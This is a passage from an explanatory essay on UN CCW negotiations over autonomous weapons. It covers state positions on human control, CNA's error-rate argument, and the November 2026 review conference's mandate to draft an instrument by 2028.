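Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that IHL already applies fully and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It also called human control important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods".

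Russia and its critics therefore agree that human control matters, but disagree about who decides what counts as control. There is a reasonable case for letting each state decide, since a coastal gun and a drone swarm need different arrangements. But a state could then count almost anything as control, and other states would have no agreed standard on which to base an objection. It could call someone a supervisor who needs 11 seconds to stop an 8-second countdown, or treat the decision to launch a drone into a jammed area as sufficient control.

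### Counting mistakes instead

CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, questioned the aim of the talks in 2018. It argued that they should aim to reduce mistaken engagements, and that human control was one way to do this. People can also exercise control throughout the process of choosing targets, not just at the moment of firing.

At the error rates assumed for its legal review, the gun with its operator fires at 5 in every 10,000 civilian aircraft. Suppose a rival gun has a better radar and no operator, and fires at 2 in 10,000. A rule requiring an operator would exclude the safer gun. If the aim is fewer mistakes, the navy should buy the rival, then find out whether adding an operator would reduce its errors further without stopping too many shots at real missiles.

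This helps correct the assumption that a person at the console is proof of safety, but it is hard to turn into an international rule. Someone has to measure the error rates in realistic conditions, and a navy has good reason to keep the results secret. Foreign governments could more easily check whether a gun has an off switch or a time limit, although they would struggle to verify even that in software.

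CNA's argument also doesn't settle the dispute for those who think the law requires a human to make certain judgements. They would welcome the rival gun's better record but still find it insufficient. Panama's concern about responsibility would also remain unless the commander who activated the gun could properly be held responsible for its mistakes.

The December draft reflects both ways of thinking. It states that human judgement and control are needed, but it also recommends displays, instructions and training partly to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements", much as a safety engineer would.

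### The review conference of November 2026

In its report, the expert group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussions.

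Two proposals put to the conference would each have committed states to drafting a treaty. A group of seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

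The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late, without that commitment. According to Jurist, it gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The timetable resembles Schialer's, but states will decide only after the drafting is finished whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed the move to regulate the weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots had by then counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

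Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as diluted. The Swiss assessment is fair with regard to the group's task, because the group must now draft an instrument instead of elements for one. But any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

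The legal form would affect how a navy reviews the gun, because the reviewer has to apply any treaty that binds the state. If the state joined a protocol that required people to be able to suspend an autonomous weapon while it operates, a gun that they could not suspend would fail the review, however low its error rate. Under a non-binding framework, the reviewer could treat the same provision as advice and approve the gun based on its limits and test results.
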